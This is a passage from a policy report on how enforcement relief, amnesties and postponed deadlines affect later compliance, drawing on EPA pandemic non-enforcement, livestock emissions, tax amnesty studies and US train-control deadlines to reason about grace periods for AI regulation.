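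At first the policy had no end date, and the EPA promised only seven days' notice before withdrawing it. On 29 June the agency announced that the policy would end on 31 August. Infections rose again in many states over the summer, but the EPA refused an extension, saying companies had had time to adapt. Keeping the one deadline it had set should have raised firms' estimate of the chance of enforcement (*q* in the earlier worked example). The agency also had a legal reason to keep the deadline, because nine states had sued over the policy in May and, according to the Congressional Research Service, intended to drop the case if the policy ended by 31 August.

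### Missing reports

Bodine argued that few companies had used the relief. Holders of federal water-pollution permits must regularly report their discharges, often monthly, and the EPA had created a code for reports that were missing because of COVID-19. By late June, about 300 of more than 49,600 facilities (0.6 per cent) had used the code.

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers that tracks federal environmental data, checked this claim against the EPA's compliance database. In *More Permission to Pollute*, Nost, Breseman and colleagues counted 325 facilities that used the code for March and April 2020 and 16,550 that filed their discharge reports for those months late or not at all. Together these facilities missed more than 350,000 reports. Companies also ran about 2,000 (40 per cent) fewer smokestack emissions tests than in the same two months of 2019.

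The gap between 325 and 16,550 may not mean that many companies used the relief without claiming it. More reports were missing than in two of the previous three springs, but in the other spring, when there was no relief, at least as many were missing. Nost and colleagues see the figures as part of a long-standing problem of companies not reporting and the agency not pursuing them. At least eight states had also warned that their computer systems might wrongly mark facilities as non-compliant. If thousands of companies were already ignoring this duty without being punished, *q* was low before the pandemic and the announcement could not have lowered it much.

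The fall in smokestack tests is larger and harder to dismiss as normal, though lockdowns could have caused much of it by keeping staff and contractors at home. Washington state, New York and New Jersey, where lockdowns began early, had a disproportionate share of the facilities that failed to file other documents, such as annual reports and inspection certificates, which gives that explanation some support. But many facilities in Oklahoma, Texas and Missouri also failed to file them.

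Companies also reported fewer breaches, with about 20,000 discharges above their permitted limits in March and April 2020, compared with 25,000 a year earlier. Factories may have been running more slowly and polluting less, but a pause in reporting would also lower the count. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 factories exceed their limits and all of them report it. If 200 factories then stop reporting, 40 of them over the limit, the count drops from 100 to 60 although no factory has changed what it discharges. The recorded breach rate also falls, from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent of the factories that report.

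Bodine answered, correctly, that the EPA can see from its databases when a report is missing. But the databases do not show what the factory discharged in the month that report should have covered.

SkyTruth, a non-profit organisation that monitors the environment with satellite images and public data, studied a reporting duty that the EPA had not relaxed. Companies must report oil and chemical spills to a national centre run by the Coast Guard, which also takes reports from the public. Sathananthan, in *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, compared the number of reports between 13 March and 31 August in 2019, 2020 and 2021, excluding railway and vehicle accidents. The 2020 total was 14 per cent below the average for the other two years, a shortfall of about 1,500 reports.

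Sathananthan attributes the shortfall to unreported spills. That assumes there were as many spills in 2020 as in the years before and after, which is doubtful because so much industry slowed down that year. About 45 per cent of reports name no responsible company, and Sathananthan thinks most of these come from passers-by, who were also out less. Some companies may have stopped reporting spills because they believed the EPA had suspended that duty too, although the memo expressly kept it in force. The data cannot separate this effect from a real fall in spills.

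### Whether pollution rose

Because reports were missing, Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, used data from government air monitors. They grouped American counties by their number of sites in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of facilities that handle toxic chemicals and must report their releases. The treated group was counties with six or more sites, at least one of which released pollution into the air. The comparison group was counties with one to five sites.

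They then used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups before and after 26 March. In simplified form, their equation for the daily level of fine particles in a county was

pollution = β × (six or more sites × after 26 March) + controls + county effect + weekday effect + error.

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and β is the extra change in the industrial counties after the announcement. The controls were stay-at-home orders and daily travel distance, measured from mobile phone data. The first version of the study covered 24 February to 25 April, so its measurements began almost four weeks before the oil industry's letter. That makes it less likely that companies had already relaxed in anticipation.

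Fine particles rose by 11.8 per cent more in the industrial counties, according to the published version of *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021). An early draft put the difference at 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre, and later drafts put it at 13 or 14 per cent. *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* (Reilly, 2020) reports that ozone rose by about 5 per cent. Persico and Johnson found no comparable gap in the same test for March 2017, 2018 and 2019, so the usual change of season does not explain the result.

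The pandemic itself might explain the increase in pollution. A journal rejected the first version of Persico and Johnson's paper after reviewers suggested that sick workers, not the absence of penalties, had caused factories to pollute more. Persico and Johnson then dropped every county that had recorded a COVID-19 case before the announcement and got a similar result. This addresses local illness, but not contractors who could not travel or supplies that did not arrive.

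Traffic is another possible cause. If cars produce a larger share of the pollution in counties with few factories, the same drop in driving would clean the air more in those counties, and a gap would open even if no factory changed its emissions. Controlling for distance travelled reduces this problem but does not remove it, because driving one mile less may not reduce pollution equally in every county. However, the first version reported that pollution rose in both groups and rose more in the industrial one, and a drop in traffic alone could not cause pollution to rise.

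The health results are also a reason for caution. Persico and Johnson link the extra pollution to 10.6 per cent more COVID-19 deaths and 53 per cent more cases. The second figure is very large for a change of less than one microgram, and the epidemic may have been taking a different course in industrial counties. A smaller study by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found that particle levels in Californian counties with oil refineries stayed at their historical average despite the lockdown, but it adds little because it rests on only two pairs of counties.

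An earlier gap in enforcement was unaffected by the pandemic. In the winter of 2018–19, the federal government shut down for 35 days and sent most EPA inspectors home. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* describes a study by Ruohao Zhang, Huan Li and Neha Khanna that compared the air around coal-fired power plants before and during the shutdown. Satellite readings of airborne particles within three kilometres of the plants rose by about 0.02; the American average reading is 0.10 to 0.15. The plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably change. Instruments measure those two gases continuously, and the programme that enforces their limits kept running during the shutdown.

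This comparison is more convincing than the one between counties because it follows the same plants over the same weeks. Cold weather or high demand for electricity should have raised emissions of all three pollutants, but only the one that depended on inspectors went up, probably because plants put less effort into controlling it.

Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) found a similar response to much shorter gaps in monitoring. Many American particle monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Satellite data showed that the air near these monitors was dirtier on days they were off, especially when a city risked breaching federal standards. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped make the air cleaner on those days. The extra pollution disappeared each time the monitors came back on. Because the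 gaps always ended on schedule, nobody had a reason to expect the rule to lapse, and polluters seem to have responded to the chance of detection on each day.

None of these studies measures compliance directly, since a plant can pollute more and still be within its permit. But if Persico and Johnson are right about the cause, plants polluted more because they were excused from monitoring, even though the EPA never relaxed the emission limits in 2020. Many of the AI duties that governments suspend are likewise duties to test, document and disclose. Researchers could detect the extra pollution only because satellites and public monitors kept measuring it when companies and inspectors did not. Outsiders can test a publicly released AI model, but they have no comparable way to check a hiring system used inside a company.

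### After August 2020

No published study appears to have checked whether the facilities that used the policy complied less than others after it ended. The evidence described so far stops in the spring or summer of 2020, except for SkyTruth's, which shows that spill reports rose by 15 per cent between 2020 and 2021, returning to roughly their earlier level. This rise is consistent with the relief having done no lasting damage to reporting, but it could also be explained by factories and passers-by going back to normal, and the relief never covered spill reporting.

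Some of the data needed for a better study already exist. State and local agencies carry out about 98.5 per cent of the checks on air polluters, and they responded differently to the pandemic. The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) that the national total in the 2020 fiscal year was only slightly below average. But at the largest sources, the number of checks fell by 88 per cent in one state or territory and rose by 234 per cent in another. A researcher could compare later breaches in places where checks fell sharply with those in places where checks continued. This would test the effect of fewer checks more than the effect of the EPA's announcement, because the announcement reached every state on the same day.

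Water permits would allow a closer test, because facilities report often and each has a long record. However, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that only about 70 per cent of permitted facilities had records complete enough for the EPA to track their compliance. Facilities with poor records are probably also the most likely to have stopped reporting.

In 2025 the federal government turned to a stronger form of relief. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time if the technology needed to meet them is not available and national security justifies the exemption. In April President Trump exempted a list of coal-fired power plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic metals. In July he also exempted some chemical plants, sterilisation companies and iron-ore processors.

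The exemption moved the coal plants' deadline for meeting the new limits from July 2027 to July 2029, and the older, weaker limits continued to apply in the meantime. It works like a postponement for the listed plants and, unlike the 2020 memo, gives them a legal defence. The original deadline has not yet arrived, so emissions data cannot show what the plants would have done without the exemption. Spending on pollution controls might show an effect sooner, since a plant that expects the exemption to be renewed in 2029 has little reason to order equipment now.

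### The livestock agreement

Barns and manure lagoons release ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, fine particles and organic gases. Federal air-pollution duties apply to a farm only if its emissions exceed certain thresholds, and in the early 2000s nobody had a reliable way to estimate those emissions. The National Academy of Sciences called on the EPA in 2002 to develop one. The agency then negotiated a plan with the industry and published it as *Animal Feeding Operations Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2005).

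Participating farms paid a penalty of between $200 and $100,000, depending on their size, and helped fund a monitoring study. In return, the EPA agreed not to sue them for certain past violations of the Clean Air Act and of two laws on reporting hazardous releases. About 2,600 operations with nearly 14,000 facilities joined, according to EPA's *National Air Emissions Monitoring Study*. The EPA could still act against an imminent and substantial danger, and states could still enforce their own rules on odour and nuisance. The deal resembled an amnesty because farms paid to settle past violations, but it also gave them a grace period because a farm did not have to determine what the Clean Air Act required of it until the EPA had published a final method for its type of animal.

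The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Issues and Animal Agriculture* describes the plan for a two-year study. Researchers completed the two years of monitoring, at 25 farms in ten states. The EPA drafted its first estimation methods in 2012, and its scientific advisers recommended changes in 2013. In 2017 the agency's Inspector General reported that, eleven years after the agreement, the EPA still had no reliable methods for deciding whether the farms complied with the law. The EPA released new drafts for pigs, poultry and dairy cattle between 2020 and 2022, and a combined draft in November 2024. It extended public comment on the combined draft to 18 August 2025 and planned to finish in the winter of 2025. In January 2026 its website still listed the methods as drafts.

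The agency had a good reason for the original relief, since a farm cannot comply with a threshold it has no way to measure. This is the situation in which the capacity account supports waiting. But the relief had no fixed end date. It lasted until the EPA finished its work, and the EPA faced no penalty for being late. The participating farms had no reason to hurry the agency either, because each further year of study delayed any pollution controls they might have to pay for.

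Critics disagree about how to end the pause. Investigate Midwest's *18 years and counting* (2023) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, found the draft methods for estimating emissions inadequate but wanted the EPA to adopt and enforce them while it worked on better ones. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, thought the study was too flawed to produce usable methods and wanted the agency to abandon the process and what it called a "federal amnesty". A coalition petitioning the EPA argued that scientific knowledge will always change and that the agency routinely estimates other industries' emissions with the best science available, which implies that the lack of a perfect method was never a sufficient reason to suspend enforcement.

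Nobody has measured whether the agreement made farms less willing to comply, because their compliance deadline has not arrived. The National Pork Producers Council submitted its *Comments to NAEMS Research Group on Draft Air Emissions Estimating Methodologies* (2025) on behalf of 1,900 producers who signed and an industry of 67,000 pig farmers. Those who did not sign could in principle serve as a comparison group, but without accepted methods for estimating emissions, no one can tell which farms in either group are over the threshold.

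While the farms waited, Congress and the EPA also changed the rules, so farms no longer have to report air emissions from animal waste under either of the two hazardous-release laws. A farm that had spent money in 2006 to prepare for this reporting would have wasted it and ended up worse off than one that did nothing. Any company that watched this happen would have reason to wait the next time.

AI regulators face a similar choice when they suspend a duty until guidance or technical standards are ready. The EPA did not settle on a method for measuring livestock emissions in two decades, even though what it had to measure was comparatively stable. AI systems change much faster, so a regulator that waits for a settled way to test them could have a new reason to wait with each generation of models.

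## Tax amnesties

A tax amnesty usually waives some or all of the penalties and interest on overdue tax for anyone who pays by a deadline, and some governments also reduce the tax itself. Most studies of banks and polluters measured behaviour while their relief lasted. Tax authorities record what each person and firm declares and pays every year, so researchers can follow taxpayers long after an amnesty.

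*Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84 countries have offered 184 amnesties since 2000. *An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) describes Pennsylvania's 2010 amnesty. The state collected $254 million, spent about $12.6 million running the programme and registered more than 1,500 businesses that had been outside the tax system.

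Those figures leave out what happens later. In *Tax Amnesties*, a review published by the International Monetary Fund, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) concluded that the costs of amnesties often exceed the benefits. They counted any later fall in compliance caused by the tax authority's loss of credibility among the costs.

### Why an amnesty could help or harm

An amnesty can bring evaders back into the tax system, because once a business has registered and declared its income, the authority knows where to send next year's bill. But it also makes evasion cheaper for anyone who expects another amnesty. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, found that compliance can rise after an amnesty if people expect any later one to come with tougher enforcement, but can fall if they expect another lax one.

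Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner (2014), in *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties*, worked out how expecting an amnesty changes the decision to evade. At a tax rate of *t*, hiding one more dollar of income saves a taxpayer *t* now. With probability *φ*, the government later grants an amnesty, and the taxpayer declares the dollar and pays *t* after all. Otherwise, the taxpayer risks a fine.

Write *p* for the chance of detection and *F*′(*x*) for the fine on the last dollar when the taxpayer is hiding an amount *x*. Let *δ* be the weight that the taxpayer gives to future costs, where 1 means full weight. The taxpayer stops hiding income at the point where the saving equals the expected later cost:

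t = δ[φt + (1 − φ)pF′(x)].

In one of their numerical examples, the tax rate is 0.3, the chance of detection is 0.25, *δ* is 0.75, and the fine is the square of the hidden income. For a taxpayer who earns 2 units, the formula gives these results.

| Believed chance of an amnesty | Income declared at first | Extra income declared if an amnesty comes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
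| 80% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the amnesty comes, the taxpayer ends up declaring 1.4 units in every row, but the amount declared on time varies. The amnesty collects most where people most expected it, so a large sum collected does not show that the policy worked.

Bayer and colleagues then added a government that grants an amnesty when it is short of money. If taxpayers expect an amnesty, they declare less, which leaves the government shorter of money and makes an amnesty more likely. Similarly, an industry that waits for a regulator to give way makes it harder for the regulator to enforce its rules. When the government's need for money is great enough, the same economy can settle in a state where amnesties are rare and most people declare their income, or in one where people declare almost nothing and an amnesty is nearly certain.

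Bayer and colleagues tested part of this model on American states between 1981 and 2011. Each additional amnesty in other states raised the chance that a state would grant one the next year by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, when the chance in an average year was about 7 per cent. They treat amnesties elsewhere as a sign of what taxpayers expected. But state governments also copy one another, which would produce the same pattern even if taxpayers did not expect an amnesty.

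### Firms in states that forgave tax

Shevlin and colleagues studied companies that were already paying tax when their state forgave others, so their work is the most direct evidence on whether forgiveness changes the behaviour of those who only observe it. Between 1980 and 2012, 39 American states offered at least one amnesty on corporate income tax, and 30 of them offered more than one.

Shevlin and colleagues calculated each publicly traded company's effective state tax rate, which is its state tax divided by its pre-tax profit. They matched companies headquartered in amnesty states with companies of similar size in the same industry and year whose home states never offered an amnesty. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' rates changed.

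After a state's first amnesty, its companies' effective tax rate fell by 0.72 percentage points relative to the matched companies. The average rate was 5.5 per cent, so they were paying about an eighth less. Shevlin and colleagues also estimated the effect by number of amnesties, and found that the rate was 0.64 points lower after the first, 0.69 after the second and 1.25 after the third or any later one. A company with a profit of $10 million would save $64,000 a year after one amnesty and $125,000 after three. The difference between the first and second amnesties could be due to chance, so the evidence that repeated amnesties lower the rate further comes from the third onwards.

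Small companies accounted for nearly all of the change. Tax authorities audit the largest companies more or less constantly, so those companies learn little from an amnesty about their own risk of being caught. The response to an amnesty in a company's home state is also easier to detect among small companies, because a company's effective rate combines its taxes in every state where it operates, and small companies operate in fewer than half as many states as large ones.

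The study has several weaknesses. A company can lower its effective tax rate through legal planning, so a lower rate does not prove that it broke the law. States choose when to grant amnesties, often in a recession. Few states have never granted one, and many of those do not tax corporate income, which makes them an unusual comparison group. The results generally held when Shevlin and colleagues excluded the states without the tax and controlled for changes in tax rates. They were weaker within two years of an amnesty, when the effective rate fell by only 0.25 points after a first amnesty and did not detectably change after a second. Tax planning takes years to set up, which may explain the delay, but a longer period also leaves more time for other causes to affect the rate.

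By one estimate, the average amnesty cost a state about $28 million in later tax from small listed companies, compared with the roughly $100 million that an average amnesty recovers. The state still gains on those figures, but the $28 million excludes private companies and individuals. If they reacted similarly, the gain could disappear.

State tax officials also told Shevlin and colleagues that an amnesty had "changed the dialogue", because taxpayers repeatedly lobbied for another. This evidence is informal, but it matches the credibility account's prediction that one concession leads to requests for more.

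Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel had earlier found that repeated amnesties brought in less money each time and were followed by larger revenue losses. But they used total state revenue, and a state with falling revenue has more reason to offer another amnesty, so the losses could have led states to repeat amnesties. Shevlin and colleagues reduced this problem by following individual companies through amnesties in different years.

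### Stopping payment before an amnesty

An amnesty can reduce compliance before it begins. Legislators usually debate one for several months to a year beforehand, and the state then advertises it. Jack Markell included an amnesty in his successful 2008 campaign for governor of Delaware, and the state held it in 2009. A business that knows an amnesty is coming can use the sales tax it has collected from customers as a free loan and hand it over when the state waives the penalty.

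In *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, Ross and Buckwalter (2013) studied 106 amnesties in American states between 1982 and 2011 to see whether taxpayers had delayed payment in anticipation of them. Of these amnesties, 81 excluded people who had fallen behind recently, typically within the last eight months. Under that exclusion, a taxpayer gained nothing by stopping payment in the months before the amnesty. If such delay was common, revenue in those months should have been higher in states with the exclusion than in states without it.

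Revenue was indeed higher. Using a standard regression, Ross and Buckwalter estimated that strategically delayed payments made up between 4.3 and 6.4 per cent of what an average amnesty recovered. States might have adopted the exclusion because they expected people to delay, which would hide some of the effect. To correct for this, they used two instrumental variables, whether the federal government often audited the state's taxpayers and whether the state taxed corporate income. Both affect a tax office's workload, which officials gave as a reason for the exclusion. The estimates then rose to between 12.9 and 16.5 per cent of the amnesty's takings.

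The conversion into shares is questionable, however. The regressions measure the change in the logarithm of revenue, so a coefficient of 0.030 would normally mean that revenue grew by about 3 percentage points more. Ross and Buckwalter treat it as 0.03 per cent when they compare it with the average amnesty, which recovered 0.7 per cent of a state's tax revenue. A 3-point effect would exceed everything that an average amnesty collects. That is too much to attribute to delayed payments alone, and suggests that states with and without the exclusion differed in other ways. The study is therefore better evidence that strategic delay happens than of how much tax it involves.

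Other evidence suggests that some people delay paying on purpose. Arkansas required participants in its 1997 amnesty to explain why they had not paid, and 44 per cent of the answers described intentional non-payment. Ross and Buckwalter note that accountants often advise clients who discover an unpaid liability to look for an amnesty before reporting it. The exclusion appears to discourage such delay, but it also turns away people who fell behind for unrelated reasons and would have used the amnesty to catch up.

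### Laboratory experiments

Governments often announce tougher enforcement along with an amnesty, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed behaviour. Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, separated the two in a laboratory experiment. Average compliance fell after an amnesty alone, rose after an increase in enforcement alone, and rose more when the same increase came with an amnesty. One possible explanation is that an amnesty lets people clear old debts before the stricter enforcement begins, so they have less reason to stay hidden.

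Bruttel and Friehe (2010), in *On the path dependence of tax compliance*, ran an experiment more like a soft launch than an amnesty, because enforcement started weak and then became strict, with no forgiveness. The 224 students earned money in each of 20 rounds by finding numbers in a grid, then chose how much to declare for a 30 per cent tax. In some groups the chance of an audit was 10 per cent, and anyone caught paid either four or eight times the tax they had evaded.

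Students who faced the lower penalty for ten rounds and then the higher one for ten declared less in the second half than students who faced the higher penalty throughout. A low chance of audit in the first half had a similar lasting effect. Students who started under strict enforcement kept declaring more after it weakened.

The students knew the exact penalty and chance of audit in each half, and a computer applied them, so doubt about enforcement cannot explain these results. Bruttel and Friehe suggest that people judge the outcome under new rules against what they were used to under the old ones. If so, a lenient start could reduce later compliance even when everyone believes the authority will enforce the rule from the announced date.

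The result may not apply to companies. Each group had only 30 to 34 students, and the experiment took less than 90 minutes. Declaring nothing always gave the highest expected earnings, because even under the stricter settings an evader lost only 80 cents on average for each euro of tax evaded. Anyone who declared income did so out of caution or honesty. A company whose lawyers recalculate the risk when the rules change may be less influenced by the rules it was used to.

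### The Dominican experiment

The largest field experiment on amnesties found no sign of later harm, though it tested something narrower than the effect of an amnesty. In 2020 the Dominican Republic let people settle known tax debts by paying 70 per cent of what they owed, and debts unknown to the tax authority by paying a percentage of their recent declared revenue. Gil and colleagues worked with the authority to send messages to people and firms in debt. The experiment covered 125,452 taxpayers, who together owed $5.2 billion, or 5.5 per cent of GDP.

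The authority divided them at random into five groups. One group received no message and another received a reminder of the terms. The other three each received the reminder with a different added paragraph: an appeal to the country's needs in the pandemic, a statement that there would be no such discounts in future, or a warning that unpaid tax could lead to prison.

Only the prison warning clearly increased the money collected. Taxpayers who received nothing paid an average of $1,925, and those who received the warning paid $491 (25 per cent) more. Gil and colleagues measured hidden debt as the amount people paid beyond what the authority knew they owed. The warning raised this amount by 48 per cent according to the abstract, but the figures in the paper give 42 per cent. This estimate is also less certain than the one for total payments.

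The "last chance" message is more relevant to deadlines. It raised the share of taxpayers who joined from 18.3 to about 19.4 per cent, and by about 5 percentage points among the largest employers. The country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, so taxpayers had grounds to doubt the message, and the government later extended this amnesty's closing date from January to December 2021. Some large firms responded anyway, which suggests that a deadline can still have an effect after repeated amnesties.

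Gil and colleagues then followed income tax payments until 2022 and found no fall among people who had received messages, but the estimates are imprecise. For the prison warning, they are consistent with anything from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 21 per cent. Because the government offered the amnesty to all five groups, the experiment shows what happened when a message persuaded more people to join, but not what would have happened without an amnesty. In a similar experiment in Argentina, which Gil and colleagues cite, Lucio Castro and Carlos Scartascini found that messages about an amnesty reduced compliance with later bills.

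### Amnesties that helped or made no difference

In another Argentine case, by contrast, compliance rose after an amnesty. A municipality of about 227,000 people let residents pay overdue property tax in instalments and waived some or all of the penalties, with larger discounts for faster payment. The share of new bills paid on time rose by about 2 percentage points relative to neighbouring municipalities. Residents who joined a payment plan improved substantially and kept paying, while the rest improved only slightly. Those who had always paid on time did not become less reliable, which might have happened if they had thought the amnesty unfair.

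Part of the improvement came about because people who joined a plan were more likely to start paying several months of tax in advance, for which the municipality gave a discount. They were also wealthier than other debtors and had paid somewhat more reliably before, so the plan attracted people who were easier to bring back into compliance. Since only one municipality offered the amnesty, some other local change could also have contributed.

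In Tuscany, by contrast, people who used an amnesty to clear old car tax bills later paid a smaller share of their new overdue bills than similar debtors who had not used it, by about 5 percentage points. Italy offered the amnesty through three laws passed between 2016 and 2018, which waived penalties and interest on old tax bills. The comparison covers only people who received an overdue notice in both 2014 and 2018. It excludes anyone who had stopped falling behind, so it probably overstates the harm to participants' compliance.

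Some amnesties mainly change when people pay. Sanchez Villalba (2017), in *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties*, found that regular amnesties in the Argentine province of Tucumán did not change long-run tax revenue, despite expecting them to reduce it by making evasion more profitable. Each amnesty raised revenue temporarily because people paid sooner. However, the revenue total could hide lower payments by some taxpayers if returning evaders paid more.

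*Forgiveness or loophole?* (Msoni, 2026) examines small and medium-sized firms after Zambia's 2017 tax amnesty. Eligible firms became about 17 per cent more likely to report any sales and 16.5 per cent more likely to pay any tax, but the amounts they reported and paid did not rise significantly.

### Why the results differ

The studies of the Argentine municipality, Tuscany and Zambia mostly cover people and firms that could use an amnesty, whereas Shevlin and colleagues studied companies that observed one. An amnesty can improve the first group's behaviour and worsen the second's, so a government that looks only at participants will miss most of the damage that the credibility account predicts.

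Enforcement explains more of the variation in compliance after amnesties than anything else. Spain granted an amnesty in 1991 while reforming its income tax. *Tax amnesties and income tax compliance*, an analysis of monthly tax receipts from 1979 to 1998, found that the amnesty had no effect on collections in the short or long term, while the legal and administrative reforms had a lasting positive effect. In Switzerland, Baselgia found in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* that 107,000 taxpayers used the country's amnesty and disclosed 42.3 billion francs because foreign banks had begun to send account information to the tax authorities automatically. Their reported wealth rose by about half on average, and the increase persisted. They had good reason to keep declaring it, because the authorities could now see the accounts.

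How likely firms think they are to be caught may also explain why large American companies hardly reacted to amnesties, while large Dominican firms reacted most strongly to the messages. Large firms were the most likely to be audited in both countries, which would make an amnesty less tempting to the American firms and a threat more believable to the Dominican ones.

Repeated amnesties give people a reason to wait for the next one. Italy has offered several debt amnesties in ten years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The fight against tax evasion* reports that the rate of collection has not risen and the backlog of unpaid debt has reached €1,331 billion. Tuscans who put off their new car tax bills may have expected another offer, which was a reasonable expectation after the three laws in quick succession. But the Italian figures have no comparison group, and a large backlog itself makes a country more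 likely to keep offering amnesties.

Earlier amnesties do not always ruin a later one. Argentina had held several with mixed results before its 2016 programme revealed assets worth 21 per cent of GDP, as *Revealing 21 per cent of GDP in hidden assets* reports. Declared foreign assets quadrupled. These figures cover only what people disclosed, so they do not show whether others evaded more in the hope of a similar offer.

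What the authority learns about the people it forgives also matters. A payment plan gives it a name, an agreed schedule and an early warning of missed instalments. A Swiss taxpayer who disclosed a foreign account could not easily hide it again. By contrast, the companies Shevlin and colleagues studied had no new obligations, because the amnesty was for other people, and they learned only that the state sometimes forgave unpaid tax.

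### From forgiven taxes to AI grace periods

A tax amnesty forgives past breaches of an existing duty, while an AI grace period usually applies to a new one. People with tax debts generally knew, or could have found out, what they owed. An amnesty reduces what they owe but does not make next year's tax easier to calculate. For a company facing a new AI rule, extra time can lower the cost of complying, according to the capacity account. The tax studies are therefore weak evidence about the main benefit of an AI grace period, and a single grace period may do less harm than a single amnesty.

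The difference matters less when relief is repeated. By the third delay, companies have had time to prepare, and what they learn from another delay is mostly how willing the authority is to enforce the rules. The American finding that tax rates fell most after the third amnesty is a warning for governments that repeatedly postpone AI rules, although no one has shown that AI companies respond as small taxpayers do.

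AI companies may stop preparing to comply once they hear rumours of relief, much as taxpayers delay payment when they expect an amnesty. American states could reduce delay among taxpayers by excluding recent debts from amnesties, because each debt has a date. An AI regulator would find it harder to tell when a company stopped work on its risk assessments, unless the regulator had asked for evidence of progress before anyone proposed a delay.

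The benefits of tax amnesties may not carry over to non-enforcement of AI safety rules. Taxpayers had to declare income, register or agree to a payment plan before the government forgave them. An AI company can often wait through a grace period without telling the regulator anything. The regulator then gives up the threat of penalties without gaining the kind of information that helped tax authorities enforce the rules afterwards.

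## Train safety systems in the United States and cookie consent in France

Relief from a rule sometimes ends with nearly every company complying. American railways originally had until the end of 2015 to install an automatic braking system, but they got more time and finished just before the final deadline in December 2020. In France, the data protection authority let websites keep an outdated form of cookie consent for 21 months, then inspected them and fined some of the largest. In both cases, there are records of how far companies met the same duty after the relief ended, but no comparison group of similar companies that got no relief.

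Congress gave the railways a postponement, whereas the French relief was a case of announced non-enforcement.

### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive checks the train's position and speed against the limits ahead and brakes if necessary. According to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018), the system is meant to prevent collisions, derailments at excessive speed, and trains running into work zones or through switches set the wrong way. In 2008, Congress required it to be installed by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

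The work was difficult partly because railways often run trains over one another's tracks, so a commuter operator's locomotive had to respond to the equipment of the freight company that owned the line. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, listed four main versions of the technology. Railways also had to obtain radio spectrum and train their staff.

In 2015, there were reports that no railway could meet the deadline and that many might halt service, according to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing. Enforcing the deadline could have stranded commuters and freight, an example of the time inconsistency described earlier. On 29 October, about two months before the deadline, a new law moved it to 31 December 2018, as the U.S. Department of Transportation later told Congress. The law allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions.

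The amended statute, the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018), gave each railway 90 days to file a revised plan. According to PolicyRisk's summary, each railway had to state in its plan how much equipment it would need and how many employees it would train, with totals for each year. The regulator could therefore see a railway falling behind long before the deadline, and could fine one that did not follow its plan.

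The table below traces installation from early 2018. It draws on two trade and news reports, Lincoln Daily News' *Two-thirds of U.S. commuter railroads may not meet crash technology deadline* and Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*, and on congressional audits, including GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). The later figures come from the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, starting with *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) and ending with its statement announcing completion (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020).

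| Date | State of installation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | In operation on 45 per cent of track owned by freight railways and 24 per cent of track owned by passenger railways | Lincoln Daily News |
| 30 June 2018 | About half of 40 railways still installing equipment | GAO |
| 31 December 2018 | Four of 41 railways finished; 36 asked for more time and one had a separate exception | Mass Transit |
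| 30 June 2019 | In operation on about 50,300 of nearly 58,000 required route miles (87 per cent) | Federal Railroad Administration |
| 31 December 2019 | More than three-quarters of 42 railways in advanced testing or operating the system on their own track, with work left to do | GAO |
| 30 September 2020 | About 223 route miles left | Federal Railroad Administration |
| 29 December 2020 | In operation on all 57,536 required route miles | Federal Railroad Administration |

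The rows do not show a single trend, because some count track and others count railways. A railway could also have the system running on its own lines but still be years from finishing if other companies' trains could not yet use it.

During the delay, people died in crashes that the system might have prevented. According to Lincoln Daily News, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents, had said by early 2018 that positive train control could have prevented several recent crashes, including deadly ones in Washington State and South Carolina. The Washington crash killed three people in December 2017 and the South Carolina crash killed two in February 2018, both after the original deadline.

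These deaths resulted from the railways' lateness, but it is harder to say how many resulted from the extension. The board's judgement is about what would have happened with a working system. If Congress had kept the 2015 deadline, railways without one would have had to stop their trains or run them illegally, and neither choice would have finished the equipment immediately. The extension is to blame only for whatever part of the later delay the railways could have avoided.

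### Did the first extension encourage delay?

Some of the record fits the credibility account. Insurance Journal's *Many Railroads Slow to Adopt Safety Technology Even After Deadline Extension* reported a government finding that many commuter and freight railways had made little progress despite the mandate. In September 2018, ten years after the original law, Route Fifty reported that only eight of 40 railways expected not to need a further extension. Four had finished by the end of that year.

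But the 2015 law had offered the extra two years from the start. A railway could have treated 2018 as the deadline for installing equipment and 2020 as the deadline for getting it all working. Asking for the second extension could therefore have been part of the plan, so it is weak evidence that anyone doubted Congress would hold to its deadline.

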